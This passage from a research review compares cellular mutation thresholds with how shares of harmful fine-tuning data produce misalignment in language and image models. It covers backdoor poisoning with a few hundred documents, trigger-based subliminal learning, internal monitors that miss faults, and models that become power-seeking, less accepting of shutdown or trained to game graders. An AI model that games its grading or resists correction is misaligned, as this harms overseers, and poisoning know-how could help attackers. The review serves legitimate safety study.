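According to Parekh, signs of contamination appeared in the model's output once the share of harmful data reached 7.5%. The test produced this output with a technique that exaggerates, word by word, whatever distinguishes the fine-tuned model from the original, so these were not the model's ordinary answers. Contamination counted as detected if more than 5% of the answers to 30 prompts were harmful, or at least two answers. There were four harmful answers at shares of 7.5% and 10%, and eight at 15% and 20%.

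Those numbers are compatible with a straight line. If harm rises in proportion to the share and the line fits the four visible results, about 7.6% of answers should be harmful at a share of 5%. A test with 30 prompts would then find fewer than two about a third of the time. At a share of 1% it would miss the harm nine times out of ten, and it would miss it at 1%, 2% and 5% together in almost one case in four. Parekh also describes the signal below 7.5% as zero. If that means no harmful answers whatsoever, the chance drops to about 2%, which would favour some kind of bend in the curve. (Both figures are rough, because they treat the answers as independent and the test reused the same prompts.)

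In the same paper, a version of this model fine-tuned on 5% harmful data had a harm rate of 70% before Parekh removed the harmful features. The two tests must differ in their prompts or in how they provoke harm, so 7.5% is the detection limit of one test, not the share at which the model starts to misbehave.

CANARY's internal signal barely grew as the share of harmful data increased. The gap between contaminated and clean models was 3.3 standard deviations at a share of 1%, 3.0 at 10% and 3.7 at 20%. Parekh's formula for the detection limit assumes that the score rises in proportion to the share. With the constants in the paper, it implies a gap of about 0.4 at 1% and 8.5 at 20%. The experiment is decent evidence that a 1% share of harmful data leaves a detectable trace in a very small model, but poor evidence for a defect that grows steadily, because the signal seems closer to being either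 present or absent.

### Wrong data and wrong answers

In *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, Ouyang, T and Jin (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples from code, finance, health or law, of which 10% to 90% were wrong. They tested each model on 100 questions from its own field and on general questions about harmful behaviour.

The paper contradicts itself on what happens when 10–25% of the data is wrong. The abstract says that performance in the field drops dramatically but moral alignment does not. The results section calls both effects insignificant. The discussion reports ten times as many dangerous and misaligned outputs, and the conclusion describes a dramatic drop in both performance and safety at 10%. The paper's tables support the results section. The table below shows the number of poor or dangerous answers per 100 questions after training on obviously wrong data and, for the finance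 models, the rate of harmful answers to general questions.

| Share of wrong data | Code | Finance | Health | Law | Harmful answers to general questions (finance) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 25% | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| 50% | 10 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 0% |
| 75% | 29 | 57 | 55 | 41 | 9.5% |
| 90% | 49 | 84 | 75 | 90 | 22.5% |

GPT-4o without fine-tuning gave four poor or dangerous answers in code and none in the other fields, so fine-tuning on data that was 10% wrong made no visible difference on this measure. Code models gave no harmful answers to general questions at any share of wrong data. Some published entries are faulty. The table of harmful answers for health repeats the finance figures line for line, and several alignment scores are listed as 0 where the counts beside them imply almost 100.

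Answer quality dropped when 10% of the training data was wrong, but the wrong data may not be the cause. The number of "excellent" finance answers fell from 89 in the original model to 16 with 10% wrong data and 14 with 25%. In health, the number fell from 92 to 42 with 10% wrong data and was 44 with 25%. If the wrong examples were responsible, adding more should have made the answers worse. Ouyang and colleagues did not fine-tune a model on correct data alone, so the drop could easily come from the fine-tuning itself, for example from a plainer style in the training answers.

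The bend in the table is striking because these questions are on the training topic. A model that copied its training mixture at random would give wrong answers half the time at a 50% share of harmful data, but these models gave them about a tenth of the time. GPT-4o's earlier knowledge presumably favours the correct answer. The test settings also matter, because Ouyang and colleagues set the temperature, which controls the randomness of word choice, to 0, so a model always wrote its most likely next word. This works somewhat like a majority vote, in that a model with a 30% inclination to begin a harmful answer would never begin one.

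### The same share in other models

Most of the results so far come from GPT-4o, and other models can respond very differently. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open models, the largest with 671 billion weights, entirely on insecure code. They compared each model with a copy fine-tuned on secure code by having both complete 240 unfinished sentences. GPT-4o became misaligned. Of the open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became misaligned in both of their training runs, and three others did in one of two.

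If training on 100% harmful data has no effect on a model, there is no threshold at lower shares, as with the carriers of Leber's mutations who never fall ill. The kind of data matters as much as the model. When Schreiber and Goldstein used reckless medical advice instead of code, all 12 models they trained became misaligned. They note that many of their test sentences concern safety and harm, which are close to the subject of the medical data. With both kinds of data, the effect tended to be stronger in larger models.

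The number of training steps and the learning rate also affect the result. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the insecure coding skill after 8 of 40 steps, with no significant misalignment, and then deteriorated sharply. For GPT-4o, Schreiber and Goldstein cut the learning rate, which sets how far each example moves the weights, to 3% of its usual value. This removed about three quarters of the misalignment and kept nearly all of the coding skill. A threshold of 25% or 75% therefore applies at most to one model, one kind of data and one training recipe.

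The harm also depends on which bad examples a data set contains, so two data sets with the same share of harmful examples can do different amounts of harm. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) estimated how much each of 5,900 examples of bad career advice contributed to misalignment in OLMo 3 7B, an open model, then checked the estimates by removing examples and retraining. The model trained on the full set gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time. Removing a random 20% of the examples changed little, while removing the most influential 20% lowered the rate to about 40%, and removing the least influential 20% raised it to almost 55%.

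Paulo and colleagues also varied the number of bad examples without changing their share. They trained on a random 5% of the set, about 295 examples, and added no good data. The model became at least as misaligned as when trained on all 5,900. In OpenAI's 5% mixtures, a similar number of bad examples among 5,700 good ones left the misalignment score at zero. The comparison is loose because the models, topics and graders differ, but it suggests that the good examples limited the misalignment. If so, they did it during training, by shifting the weights in the opposite direction, whereas the normal copies in a cell compensate while the cell is running.

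### Threshold, coarse test or both

Both explanations have some support, but a coarse test explains more of the results. The apparent thresholds of 7.5% in CANARY and 100% in the Llama models moved when the test changed. OpenAI's pass mark and the temperature of 0 in Ouyang and colleagues' tests could each make a smooth curve look like a threshold. None of these experiments tested enough shares of harmful data near the apparent threshold to distinguish a jump from a steep slope.

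The flat stretch that Dubiński and colleagues found on standard questions is real, at least for GPT-4o, because 2,400 answers would have revealed a misalignment rate of 1%. But the same models misbehaved in about a fifth of their answers when the prompt looked like code. Unlike a cell below its threshold, these models had no spare capacity. The fault was present, but the standard questions did not bring it out.

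The claim that the internal defect grows steadily rests mainly on the toxic persona feature, which rose smoothly with the share of harmful data in the code and health mixtures. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) provides some indirect support. The researchers measured how strongly a model's internal numbers mark a statement as true or false. After training on harmful data, a version of Llama with 70 billion weights gave misaligned answers only 6% of the time, but false statements that denied or excused historical atrocities had moved 28% of the way from "false" to "true" on the internal measure. The shift was larger in models whose misbehaviour the researchers had elicited more strongly, though they did not vary the share of harmful data.

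However, internal readings don't always give the earlier warning. For some kinds of statement, Sturgeon and colleagues found strong misbehaviour with little internal shift. An auditor who relied only on internal readings would have missed faults that a few direct questions could expose.

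## One model tested with its reasoning on and off

In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (October 2026), Jerry Kaplan, who teaches computer science at Stanford University, fine-tuned a small open model on medical advice. The model's behaviour hardly changed until more than three quarters of the advice was harmful. When Kaplan switched off its reasoning, the same model gave far more misaligned answers. This is the closest AI parallel to a cell that compensates for a defect.

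Qwen3.5-9B, a model with about 9 billion weights, can write out its reasoning before it answers, and whoever runs it can turn this step off with a setting. Kaplan trained versions of it on 6,000 medical questions, replacing between 0 and 100% of the correct answers with subtly harmful ones. The questions and the amount of training were the same for every version. Kaplan used Llama 3.1 8B, which has no reasoning step, as a comparison.

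The main test measures self-interest by whether a model declines offers of more resources, access or autonomy than its task needs. It has 30 question stems, each worded six ways. Another language model classified the answers, and only a clear refusal counted as aligned. Kaplan compared each version with the one trained only on correct advice, so the comparison excludes changes that any fine-tuning would cause.

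### How small a change the test could find

Every version answered every question twice. Since both sets came from the same model, any difference between them had to be noise. Across 40 combinations of model and setting, the two sets typically differed by about 3 percentage points, and the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in two of them, the number expected by chance. This null test comes from Kaplan's earlier work on methods that make models cheaper to run, *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (2026).

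Most of the noise came from randomness in the models' answers. The classifier contributed only 2–16% of it, so asking more questions would improve precision much more than improving the classifier.

Kaplan defines the smallest detectable change as the one the test would find 80% of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors. With reasoning on, this was 3.2 points for the version trained on 75% harmful advice. Answers varied more with reasoning off, and the smallest detectable change was 8 points for the version trained on 25%. The study's test of harmful requests had only 35 questions and could miss changes of 11 to 23 points.

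### The same weights, two different curves

The table shows the percentage-point change in aligned answers on self-interest. The last column shows an internal reading for power-seeking in Qwen, as a percentage of its value in the fully harmful version.

| Harmful share | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama | Power-seeking reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5% | 0.0 | not tested | not tested | −1% |
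| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | not tested | 20% |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | not tested | 49% |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 | 71% |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 | 94% |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 | 100% |

With reasoning on, the results fit the hypothesis of a hidden defect. The internal reading rises while behaviour stays flat, until behaviour changes somewhere between 75% and 90%. At 75%, the 90% interval for the change in behaviour runs from −2.9 to +0.9 points, so a large drop is unlikely. A second model trained on the same data from a different random start showed a change of −2.3 points.

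With reasoning off, the hypothesis fits the results much less well, because behaviour declines roughly in proportion to the share of harmful advice. A straight line from zero to −42.9 at 100% would pass through −10.7 at 25% and −21.5 at 50%. The measured drops are smaller, which suggests the decline may start slowly, but the measurement at 25% is too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

The rate of harmful medical advice rose more linearly. With reasoning off, the models gave harmful answers to 8% of new medical questions at a 25% share, 25% at 50%, 42% at 75% and 54% at 100%. With reasoning on, the rate never exceeded 7%. All these figures are too low, because the classifier flagged only 77% of answers known to be harmful. If it missed the same proportion here, the true rate at 100% with reasoning off was about 70%.

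The shape also depended on the behaviour. Kaplan tested whether the models accepted being stopped or modified by their operators. Even with reasoning off, acceptance fell by only 1.7 points at 25% and 2.8 at 50%, then by 10.1 at 75%. That looks more like a threshold, though this test could not reliably detect changes below about 9 points.

### What the internal readings measured

The readings use a method from Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*. For each of seven traits, they write one set of instructions that encourages the trait and another that discourages it. They record the model's internal numbers under both sets, average the numbers for each set, and subtract one average from the other to get a direction in the space of those numbers. The reading is how far a fine-tuned model has moved along this direction,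 averaged over 115 neutral prompts.

Kaplan's readings at low shares of harmful data are weaker evidence than they appear in the table. Two versions trained on the same fully harmful data from different random starts differed by 16% of the full shift in power-seeking, and by about 20% on some other traits. If training adds as much noise at a 25% share as at 100%, a reading of 20% there is barely above the noise. The rise is much clearer from 50% onwards.

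The near-zero power-seeking reading at 7.5% also contrasts with the internal signals OpenAI found at 5% and Parekh at 1%. Kaplan's harmlessness reading had already reached 23% at 7.5%. Kaplan considers harmlessness the noisiest trait because its full shift is the smallest, yet its readings differed by only 2% between the two random starts. One pair of training runs is too little evidence to tell whether the early rise is real.

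A larger problem is that harmless training also moved the readings. Training Qwen on correct advice alone shifted its power-seeking reading by roughly twice the additional shift from harmful content, yet this version gave no fewer aligned answers on self-interest. Suppose that the harmful content adds 100 units and that both shifts point the same way. An auditor who compared each version with the original model would measure about 200 units after harmless training, 220 with 25% harmful advice and 300 with 100%, so most of the measured shift would come from ordinary fine-tuning. To isolate the effect of the harmful content, the auditor needs a matched benign control, which is a model trained in the same way on good answers to the same questions.

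Nghiem and colleagues ran such a control, training models on either dangerous or harmless advice about extreme sports. The overall shift after harmless training was 72% as large as after dangerous training in Llama and 65% as large in Qwen 2.5, close to the two thirds calculated above. They could still tell the two kinds of training apart by the pattern across all seven traits. Their monitor missed 6.2% of the dangerous versions and wrongly flagged 0.9% of the safe ones, but they had first calibrated it on training runs whose behaviour they had already measured.

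Their monitor also gave little advance warning. In 24 other training runs that became dangerous, it raised the alarm before the behavioural test in four, at the same checkpoint in 16, and later in four. None of these tests involved a separate reasoning step. Kaplan's Llama results are similar. By a 75% share, the power-seeking reading had reached 94% of its full shift and behaviour was already clearly worse. The large gap between internal readings and behaviour appeared only in Qwen with reasoning on.

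### A few sentences of reasoning are enough

Kaplan next cut off Qwen's reasoning after a fixed number of tokens (words or pieces of words) and made it answer. The figures are again changes in self-interest, measured in points.

| Reasoning allowed | 75% harmful | 100% harmful |
|---|---|---|
| None | −20.9 | −39.8 |
| 256 tokens | −4.7 | −20.4 |
| 1,024 tokens | −1.7 | −15.6 |
| 4,096 tokens | −4.4 | −16.9 |

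At a 75% share, 256 tokens of reasoning removed about four fifths of the change, even though the model had usually not finished reasoning by then. At a 100% share, they removed only about half.

With 4,096 tokens, the 4.4-point drop at 75% was detectable, unlike the 1.2-point drop in the main experiment. One difference is that the main experiment discarded and retried replies that reached the 8,000-token limit without an answer. If the longest reasoning tends to precede worse answers, as an exploratory comparison suggests, discarding those replies made the flat stretch look flatter.

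The first row also repeats an earlier measurement. With no reasoning, the 75% version dropped by 30.4 points in the main experiment and by 22.9 in the next one. There is little doubt that the change is real, but its size is uncertain.

Kaplan then replaced the reasoning with 256 tokens of filler, either rows of dots or one repeated sentence about thinking carefully. At a 75% share, the drop was about 15 points with either filler, 22.9 with no reasoning or filler, and 4.7 with the model's own reasoning. Filler therefore seems to reduce the drop about 45% as much as real reasoning does, but this is tentative because the difference between filler and no reasoning was statistically clear in only one of four comparisons.

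However, filler can itself affect a model's performance. In *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), adding 100 to 500 meaningless tokens between a question and its answer raised a DeepSeek model's accuracy on one kind of addition problem from 54% to about 72%. A model performs computation at every token, so even a row of dots can give it room for useful work. If filler changed a model's alignment, that would therefore not prove that the format of a reasoning step alone was responsible.

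Qwen could also have reached a misaligned conclusion in its reasoning and then written an acceptable answer. MacDiarmid and colleagues saw this in another model in 2025. Kaplan scored the end of the reasoning separately and found little sign of the pattern. In the 75% version, 94.8% of the reasoning and 95.1% of the answers were aligned, and misaligned reasoning came before an aligned answer in only 6 of 349 cases. In the 100% version, aligned reasoning followed by a misaligned answer was more common than the reverse, occurring in 22 of 335 replies. The check is coarse because Kaplan had validated the classifier only on answers.

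### Why might reasoning remove the change?

Kaplan offers three explanations, which could all be partly true.

Reasoning made every version more aligned, including the one trained on correct advice, which gave aligned answers 96.6% of the time with reasoning on and 87.8% with it off. Near the top of a scale, the same underlying change produces a smaller difference in scores because of the ceiling effect.

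By a rough calculation, the ceiling could by itself account for the flat result at a 25% share, and for more than half of the gap between the two settings at 75%, but not all of it. With reasoning off, a 75% share multiplied the odds of a misaligned answer by about 5.3. If it did the same with reasoning on, aligned answers would fall from 96.6% to about 84%, a drop of 12 points. The measured drop was 1.2 points. At a 25% share, the same calculation gives a drop of only 1.5 points, which the test would probably have missed.

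**Mode mismatch.** Kaplan's training examples contained questions and answers but no reasoning. The training may have mainly changed how the model answers directly, leaving its behaviour after a reasoning step mostly unchanged. This would resemble the results of Dubiński and colleagues, whose models misbehaved when a prompt looked like the training data. It would also explain why filler might help, since any text in the reasoning step makes the context less like the training examples.

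But the effects of training with reasoning off can carry over when it is on. In *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* (2026), a model trained to classify texts with a single token also improved at the task with reasoning on. In 2025, Chua and colleagues trained a larger Qwen model on harmful medical advice with reasoning off, and still found misaligned answers with reasoning on. Kaplan's fully harmful version also misbehaved in both settings. So the barrier between the two modes must be partial.

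The modes are not completely separate, and switching reasoning off may only reduce it. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) reports that an earlier Qwen model with reasoning switched off still wrote "wait", a word typical of written reasoning, 646 times on a mathematics test.

The model's original safety training may survive in its weights, and reasoning may help that training outweigh the newer harmful training. This explanation fits two of Kaplan's findings, that real reasoning worked better than filler and that the reasoning was aligned.

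Separate evidence suggests that safe behaviour can survive fine-tuning. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples made a version of Llama 3.1 8B comply with 85.7% of harmful requests. When the researchers started its answers with a fixed refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry", the rate fell to 34.9%. Since the phrase contains no safety knowledge, the model must have kept some after fine-tuning.

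*Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2026) found that several models recommended honesty more often when they reasoned first. The content of the reasoning explained only part of this. Another model that read the reasoning could predict about 97% of the honest recommendations, but did no better than chance on the deceptive ones. Deceptive choices were also easier to overturn by rewording the question or adding noise to the model's internal numbers. Yuan and colleagues suggest that honesty is a more stable state, to which a model tends to return as it generates text. Something similar could have happened in Kaplan's models, whether or not their reasoning contained a good argument.

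Other results make it doubtful that reasoning usually restores safe behaviour. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) could use a model's internal activations at the first token of its reasoning to predict fairly well whether it would refuse a request. None of their four main models got better at both refusing harmful requests and accepting harmless ones when reasoning was turned on. In *When Thinking Backfires* (2025), Qwen3-32B gave misaligned responses to 23.1% of the requests in one safety benchmark with reasoning on and 7.6% with it off. These models had not undergone harmful fine-tuning, so they may have had little safe behaviour to restore. Still, Kaplan's result does not reflect a general rule that reasoning makes models safer.

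### Experiments that would separate the explanations

Kaplan proposes training the model on the same medical answers with reasoning included. If mode mismatch is the main cause, the change should then appear at lower shares with reasoning on. Neutral reasoning text would make the result easier to interpret, because text that argues for bad advice would also teach the model to reason badly and could weaken the restoring effect.

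In a related experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained DeepSeek-V3.1 on deliberately wrong trivia answers, with an instruction that explained the errors as a game. When later given the same instruction, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 3.1% of the time if the training data included reasoning and 6.3% if it did not. They tested the model only with reasoning off, so the experiment does not show whether reasoning during the test would conceal the change.

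Harder questions would test whether the ceiling is hiding a difference between the two versions. Suppose that, with reasoning on, the version trained on correct advice gave only 70% aligned answers. If the harmful training still multiplied the odds of a misaligned answer by 5.3, the 75% version would give about 30% aligned answers. If the two versions stayed close together instead, the ceiling would not be the reason for their similar scores.

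### How far the result reaches

The study has one author and tests two small models. Most shares had only one training run, so the evidence that the jump falls between 75% and 90% includes only single runs at 90%, 95% and 99%, though these agree with each other. Readings of the unmodified model differed by up to 3 points between servers, and the series with reasoning on compares versions that ran on different servers. Server differences could account for a drop of 1 or 2 points in that series, but not for the drop of 8.7 points. The comparison with reasoning off used a single server.

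Kaplan chose the self-interest and oversight tests because these two traits had changed most in a pilot, by about 18 and 16 points. The overall score across seven traits had fallen by only 2.6 points, well within the noise. Choosing traits this way tends to exaggerate an effect, so Kaplan wrote new questions for the main study, in which the drop in self-interest was 12 points. The result applies to traits that harmful training is known to affect, not to alignment in general. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* also found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment can differ greatly in the kinds of misaligned behaviour they show.

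It is unknown whether reasoning would conceal as much in a large model. In *SafeRBench* (2025), reasoning made the smallest and largest Qwen3 models riskier but mid-sized ones safer, so there is no simple trend to extrapolate. The second training topic, risky financial advice, adds little evidence because Kaplan trained Qwen on it only at 100% and tested that version only with reasoning on.

### Compared with a cell

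The best biological match for Kaplan's 75% version is a defective cybrid that survives on glycolysis in a rich culture medium. In both cases the defect stays the same while the test conditions change, and output looks normal as long as a second process is available. Kaplan's comparison is unusually well controlled because the weights were identical in both settings.

Whether this counts as compensation depends on the explanation. If reasoning restores the original safety training, an older, sound tendency is offsetting a newer, harmful one, which is reasonably close to what happens in the cell. If the cause is mode mismatch, nothing is compensating, because the fault is not in use, like a mutation in a gene that a tissue does not need. To the extent that the ceiling is responsible, the flat stretch comes from an insensitive test.

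The comparison to spare capacity in the strict sense is looser, because Kaplan's study does not identify a component that weakens. The percentage of harmful advice also describes the training data, not how much of a working supply remains. In the simple model of a cell, a mutant load of 100% leaves no normal copies and so no output. Qwen trained on 100% harmful advice still gave aligned answers on self-interest 84.5% of the time with reasoning on, and about 45% of the time with it off.

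## Experiments in which small shares matter or the share misleads

Unlike mutant mtDNA, harmful training data can do visible harm even at a very small share, and adding good data does not always help. Researchers have planted a hidden behaviour in a language model using about two millionths of its training data. In another study, clean examples strengthened the effect of bad ones. In image models, the harm grew from the lowest shares tested.

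### A few hundred documents

A backdoor is a behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. An attacker may be able to plant one by slipping documents into the training data, which is called poisoning. Earlier studies had described the size of such an attack as a share of the data, for example 0.1%. Large models train on so much text that planting 0.1% of it would be impractical, so the danger seemed to shrink as models grew.

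In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. Each training set included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents meant to teach the model a harmless behaviour, writing gibberish after a trigger. The behaviour took hold at every model size with 250 documents, but not with 100.

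The 250 poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, or 420,000 in total, which is 0.007% of the smallest training set and 0.00016% of the largest. The share fell by a factor of 43, but the outcome hardly changed. The threshold is a count of somewhere between 100 and 250 poisoned documents, not a share of the training data.

One possible objection is that model size and the amount of text mostly rose together. Larger models learn more from each example, which could have offset the dilution. But the group also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text, with the same result. Fine-tuning gave a similar picture when they varied the clean data for one model, Llama 3.1 8B, from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. With n as the size of the data set and b as the number of poisoned examples, they fitted this formula to how often the backdoor worked:

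success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^b)

Under the fitted formula, a 50% success rate requires about 17 poisoned examples in a set of 1,000 and about 20 in a set of 100,000. The group warns that many other formulas would fit the data, so these numbers are only a rough guide to how little the clean data mattered.

The required number of poisoned examples depends on the learning rate. When the group cut the learning rate for GPT-3.5 Turbo to a sixteenth, the number rose from 20 to 90. Clean data also had a much larger effect when it came after the poisoned examples. In Llama, a long run of clean fine-tuning at that stage brought the backdoor's success rate down to nearly zero. Souly and colleagues did not establish whether a backdoor of this kind would survive the full safety training of a commercial model.

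An ordinary behavioural test would probably miss such a backdoor, because the test would not contain the trigger. On eight standard benchmarks, a poisoned model with 6.9 billion weights scored within one percentage point of the clean original.

### Clean data that strengthens the effect

Clean data barely mattered in Souly and colleagues' work, but *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which clean data was necessary. Its main experiment uses subliminal learning, in which one model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the trait isn't visible there.

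The group instructed Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. It wrote plain lists of digits. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy on 5,000 of these lists, and it never answered in German. They added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. The copy trained on this mixture gave German answers to 72% of ordinary questions that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

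Longer training does not explain the change. A copy trained on only the 5,000 lists for as many steps still gave no German answers. Training on 100,000 lists from the German-speaking version, with no clean ones, produced at most 4% German answers.

The group also fixed the total at 30,000 lists and varied the poisoned share. German answers rose from 0% with no poisoned lists to 58.7% at a 30% share, then fell back to 0% when every list was poisoned. In a second set of runs, the rate at a 30% share was 36.7%, and the peak was 46% at a 35% share. There is therefore good support for the rise and fall, but the height and position of the peak remain uncertain. A mutation with a similar curve would disable a cell at a load of 30% but leave it healthy at 100%.

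The effect depended on the trigger. When the group removed the names from all the examples, German answers fell to 0% in all nine settings they tried, including some that had reached over 90%. The clean examples also had to resemble the poisoned ones. Replacing the clean number lists with general instructions and answers also gave 0%.

### Why contrast matters

Clarke and colleagues explain this with a regression model, a statistical method that divides an outcome among its possible causes. Every poisoned example contains both the name Michael and the task of continuing a number list, so either could account for the trait. Training favours small changes to the weights, and attaching the trait to the task takes a smaller change because the model represents the task much more strongly than the name. Ordinary questions contain no number list, so the trait does not appear. Clean lists contain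 the task without the trait, which makes the name the better explanation.

Let p be the number of poisoned examples, k the number of clean ones, and q how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The fraction of the trait that becomes attached to the trigger is

L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + qk))

The constant a expresses how strongly training resists a change tied to the task, and c expresses how strongly it resists a change tied to the name, with a much smaller than c. With the paper's illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, L is 3% for 5,000 poisoned examples alone. Adding 100,000 perfectly matched clean examples raises L to 76%, while adding unrelated ones leaves it at 3%. The rate of German answers should rise with L, though L is not that rate.

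The formula also implies that adding clean data cannot make up for having too few poisoned examples. As k grows, L approaches 1/(1 + c/p), which is 77% for 5,000 poisoned examples but 21% for 400. In the experiment with 100,000 clean lists, 5,000 poisoned ones led to 72% German answers, 500 led to 18% and 400 led to none. So this effect, like the gibberish backdoor, needs a minimum number of poisoned examples.

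Some results don't fit the formula. With perfectly matched clean data, it puts the peak at a 50% share. A peak at 30–35% would require q to be about 0.2 or 0.3, which seems low for clean examples of the same task. The formula also gives almost no effect without clean data, however many poisoned examples there are, but another model, Gemma-3-4b, learned the trait from 50,000 poisoned lists alone. Extreme dilution also weakened the effect. With 500 poisoned lists, the two runs with 25,000 clean lists peaked at 10% and 24% German answers, and the two with 200,000 peaked at 0% and 2%. Training in these runs adjusted the weights after each batch of 128 examples, and the trait seems to fade once batches average less than one poisoned example.

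The group also measured how far two of the trained models had moved along the direction in their internal numbers that corresponds to an instruction to answer in German. A model trained on 100,000 poisoned lists alone had moved 14% of the full distance on prompts with the name Michael and 7% on prompts with other names, though it never answered in German. The model trained on the mixture had moved 82% of the distance on prompts with Michael. The model trained only on poisoned data therefore has a small internal defect and normal behaviour, as the hidden-defect hypothesis requires, but its share of poisoned data is 100%, where the hypothesis predicts the worst behaviour.

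The effect was much smaller for misalignment than for German answers, which are harmless. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on examples of gaming a task's grading criteria, each with an instruction to do so. After training on only those examples, the model gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of unrelated questions under the same instruction, compared with 4.3% before training. When the examples made up 20% of a data set of the same size, the rate was 15.7%. Under an ordinary instruction, the rate stayed near its original level. These are peak rates from small models, so they show that the effect can extend to harmful behaviour but are weak evidence of its size in a commercial system.

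### Image models with no flat start

The main experiments in both studies concerned behaviour tied to a trigger. Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, instead measured a general tendency to produce harmful output in text-to-image models. They trained the same 1.2-billion-weight model on sets of about 8 million images that differed in the share of unsafe ones, such as images of violence or nudity. Each model then made 10,000 images, 9,000 from prompts that tried to elicit unsafe content and 1,000 from safe prompts, and a classifier counted the unsafe images.

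| Unsafe share of training images | Unsafe images, all prompts | Unsafe images, safe prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% | 1.2% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% | 0.9% |
| 5% | 25.5% | 1.0% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% | 0.5% |

Output from the full set of prompts follows nearly the reverse of a threshold curve. The rate rises by about 3.4 points for each percentage point of unsafe data up to 1.2%, by 1.3 points from there to 5%, and by 0.2 points after that. The rate for a later model with 0.6% unsafe images also fell between the rates for the 0% and 1.2% models. Three other classifiers gave different absolute rates, but all showed the rate rising as the share of unsafe data increased from 0% to 1.2% to 5%.

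Friedrich and colleagues describe the result at 1.2% as a 17-fold amplification (20.6 divided by 1.2). This is misleading because the model with no unsafe training images already had a rate of 16.6%, and the same division would give it an infinite amplification. The unsafe images added about 4 points, or 3.4 times their share. At a share of 9.6%, they added 9.8 points, almost the same as their share. The ratio also depends on the prompts, nine tenths of which sought unsafe content. On safe prompts, 0.9% of the images from the model trained on 1.2% unsafe images were unsafe, slightly less than the training share.

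Labelling errors don't explain most of the high baseline. When the group kept only images that all four classifiers considered safe, the rate fell from 16.6% to 13.6%. Replacing the part of the model that interprets the prompt with a version trained for safety lowered it to 9.6%. The model can probably combine harmless things it has learned into a harmful image if someone asks for one. In a cell, by contrast, a mutant load of zero means no defect from that mutation.

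The difference between 0% and 1.2% is probably real. The group trained five models at each share, and every model with 1.2% unsafe data had a higher average than every model with none. The overall averages were 21.8% with unsafe data and 17.7% without. However, the first row and first column of the published results grid are identical for both shares, so some figures may be copies. The exact shape of the curve is less certain, because the group fitted four parameters to data from only four shares.

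Testing only on safe prompts would not have revealed the trend. Rates on them stayed between 0.5% and 1.5% in all seven main models, with no pattern. With 1,000 prompts per model, that test could easily miss a doubling from 1% to 2%.

### Does the share or the number govern?

Friedrich and colleagues also varied the size of the training set and concluded that the share of unsafe images matters, not their number. The last column of the table shows the unsafe share multiplied by the 25.6 million images that each model processed during training, counting repeats.

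| Training images | Unsafe images | Unsafe share | Unsafe output | Times the model saw an unsafe image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.94 million | 96,000 | 1.2% | 20.6% | 0.31 million |
| 1 million | 12,100 | 1.2% | 21.5% | 0.31 million |
| 100,000 | 1,200 | 1.2% | 23.5% | 0.31 million |
| 1 million | 96,000 | 9.6% | 26.2% | 2.46 million |

The same 96,000 unsafe images did more harm in the smaller set, so their number alone cannot explain the results. But every model trained for the same length of time, so a model with a smaller set trained on each image more often. The number of times a model trained on an unsafe image fits the results as well as the share of unsafe images does.

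To separate the effect of the share of unsafe images from that of the number seen, the group trained a model on 0.6% unsafe images for twice as long, so that it saw about as many in total as the 1.2% model had. On a smaller set of 4,000 prompts, its rate was 18.8%, compared with 20.0% for the 1.2% model, and the rate had barely changed during the extra training. This is weak evidence that the share matters more. The difference is only about 1.4 standard errors and the 0.6% model was trained only once, although neighbouring checkpoints show a difference in the same direction.

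The contrast with Souly and colleagues is therefore smaller than the words "share" and "number" suggest. They trained for longer on larger training sets, so the number of poisoned documents stayed the same while their share fell. In the image experiment, the length of training was fixed, so a higher share meant more encounters with bad data. A rule that counts encounters would be compatible with both sets of main results. Only the 0.6% model is evidence against applying that rule to general tendencies.

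### When clean data competes

A plausible way to reconcile the studies is that clean examples weaken a bad lesson only if they teach something different about the same kind of input. Clean documents never contain the trigger, so even after many more are added, every example with the trigger is still a bad one. But when the bad lesson is a general tendency, such as giving harmful advice, examples of good advice also affect how the model answers the next request.

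Another experiment by Clarke and colleagues comes close to a direct test. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 1,500 examples of risky financial advice, and 19–25% of its answers became misaligned. Adding 30,000 clean examples reduced this to 3–6%, about the level of the original model. They then repeated the mixture with a trigger added to the bad examples. The clean data still removed the general tendency but not the triggered one, as 3–5% of answers were misaligned without the trigger and 49–54% with it.

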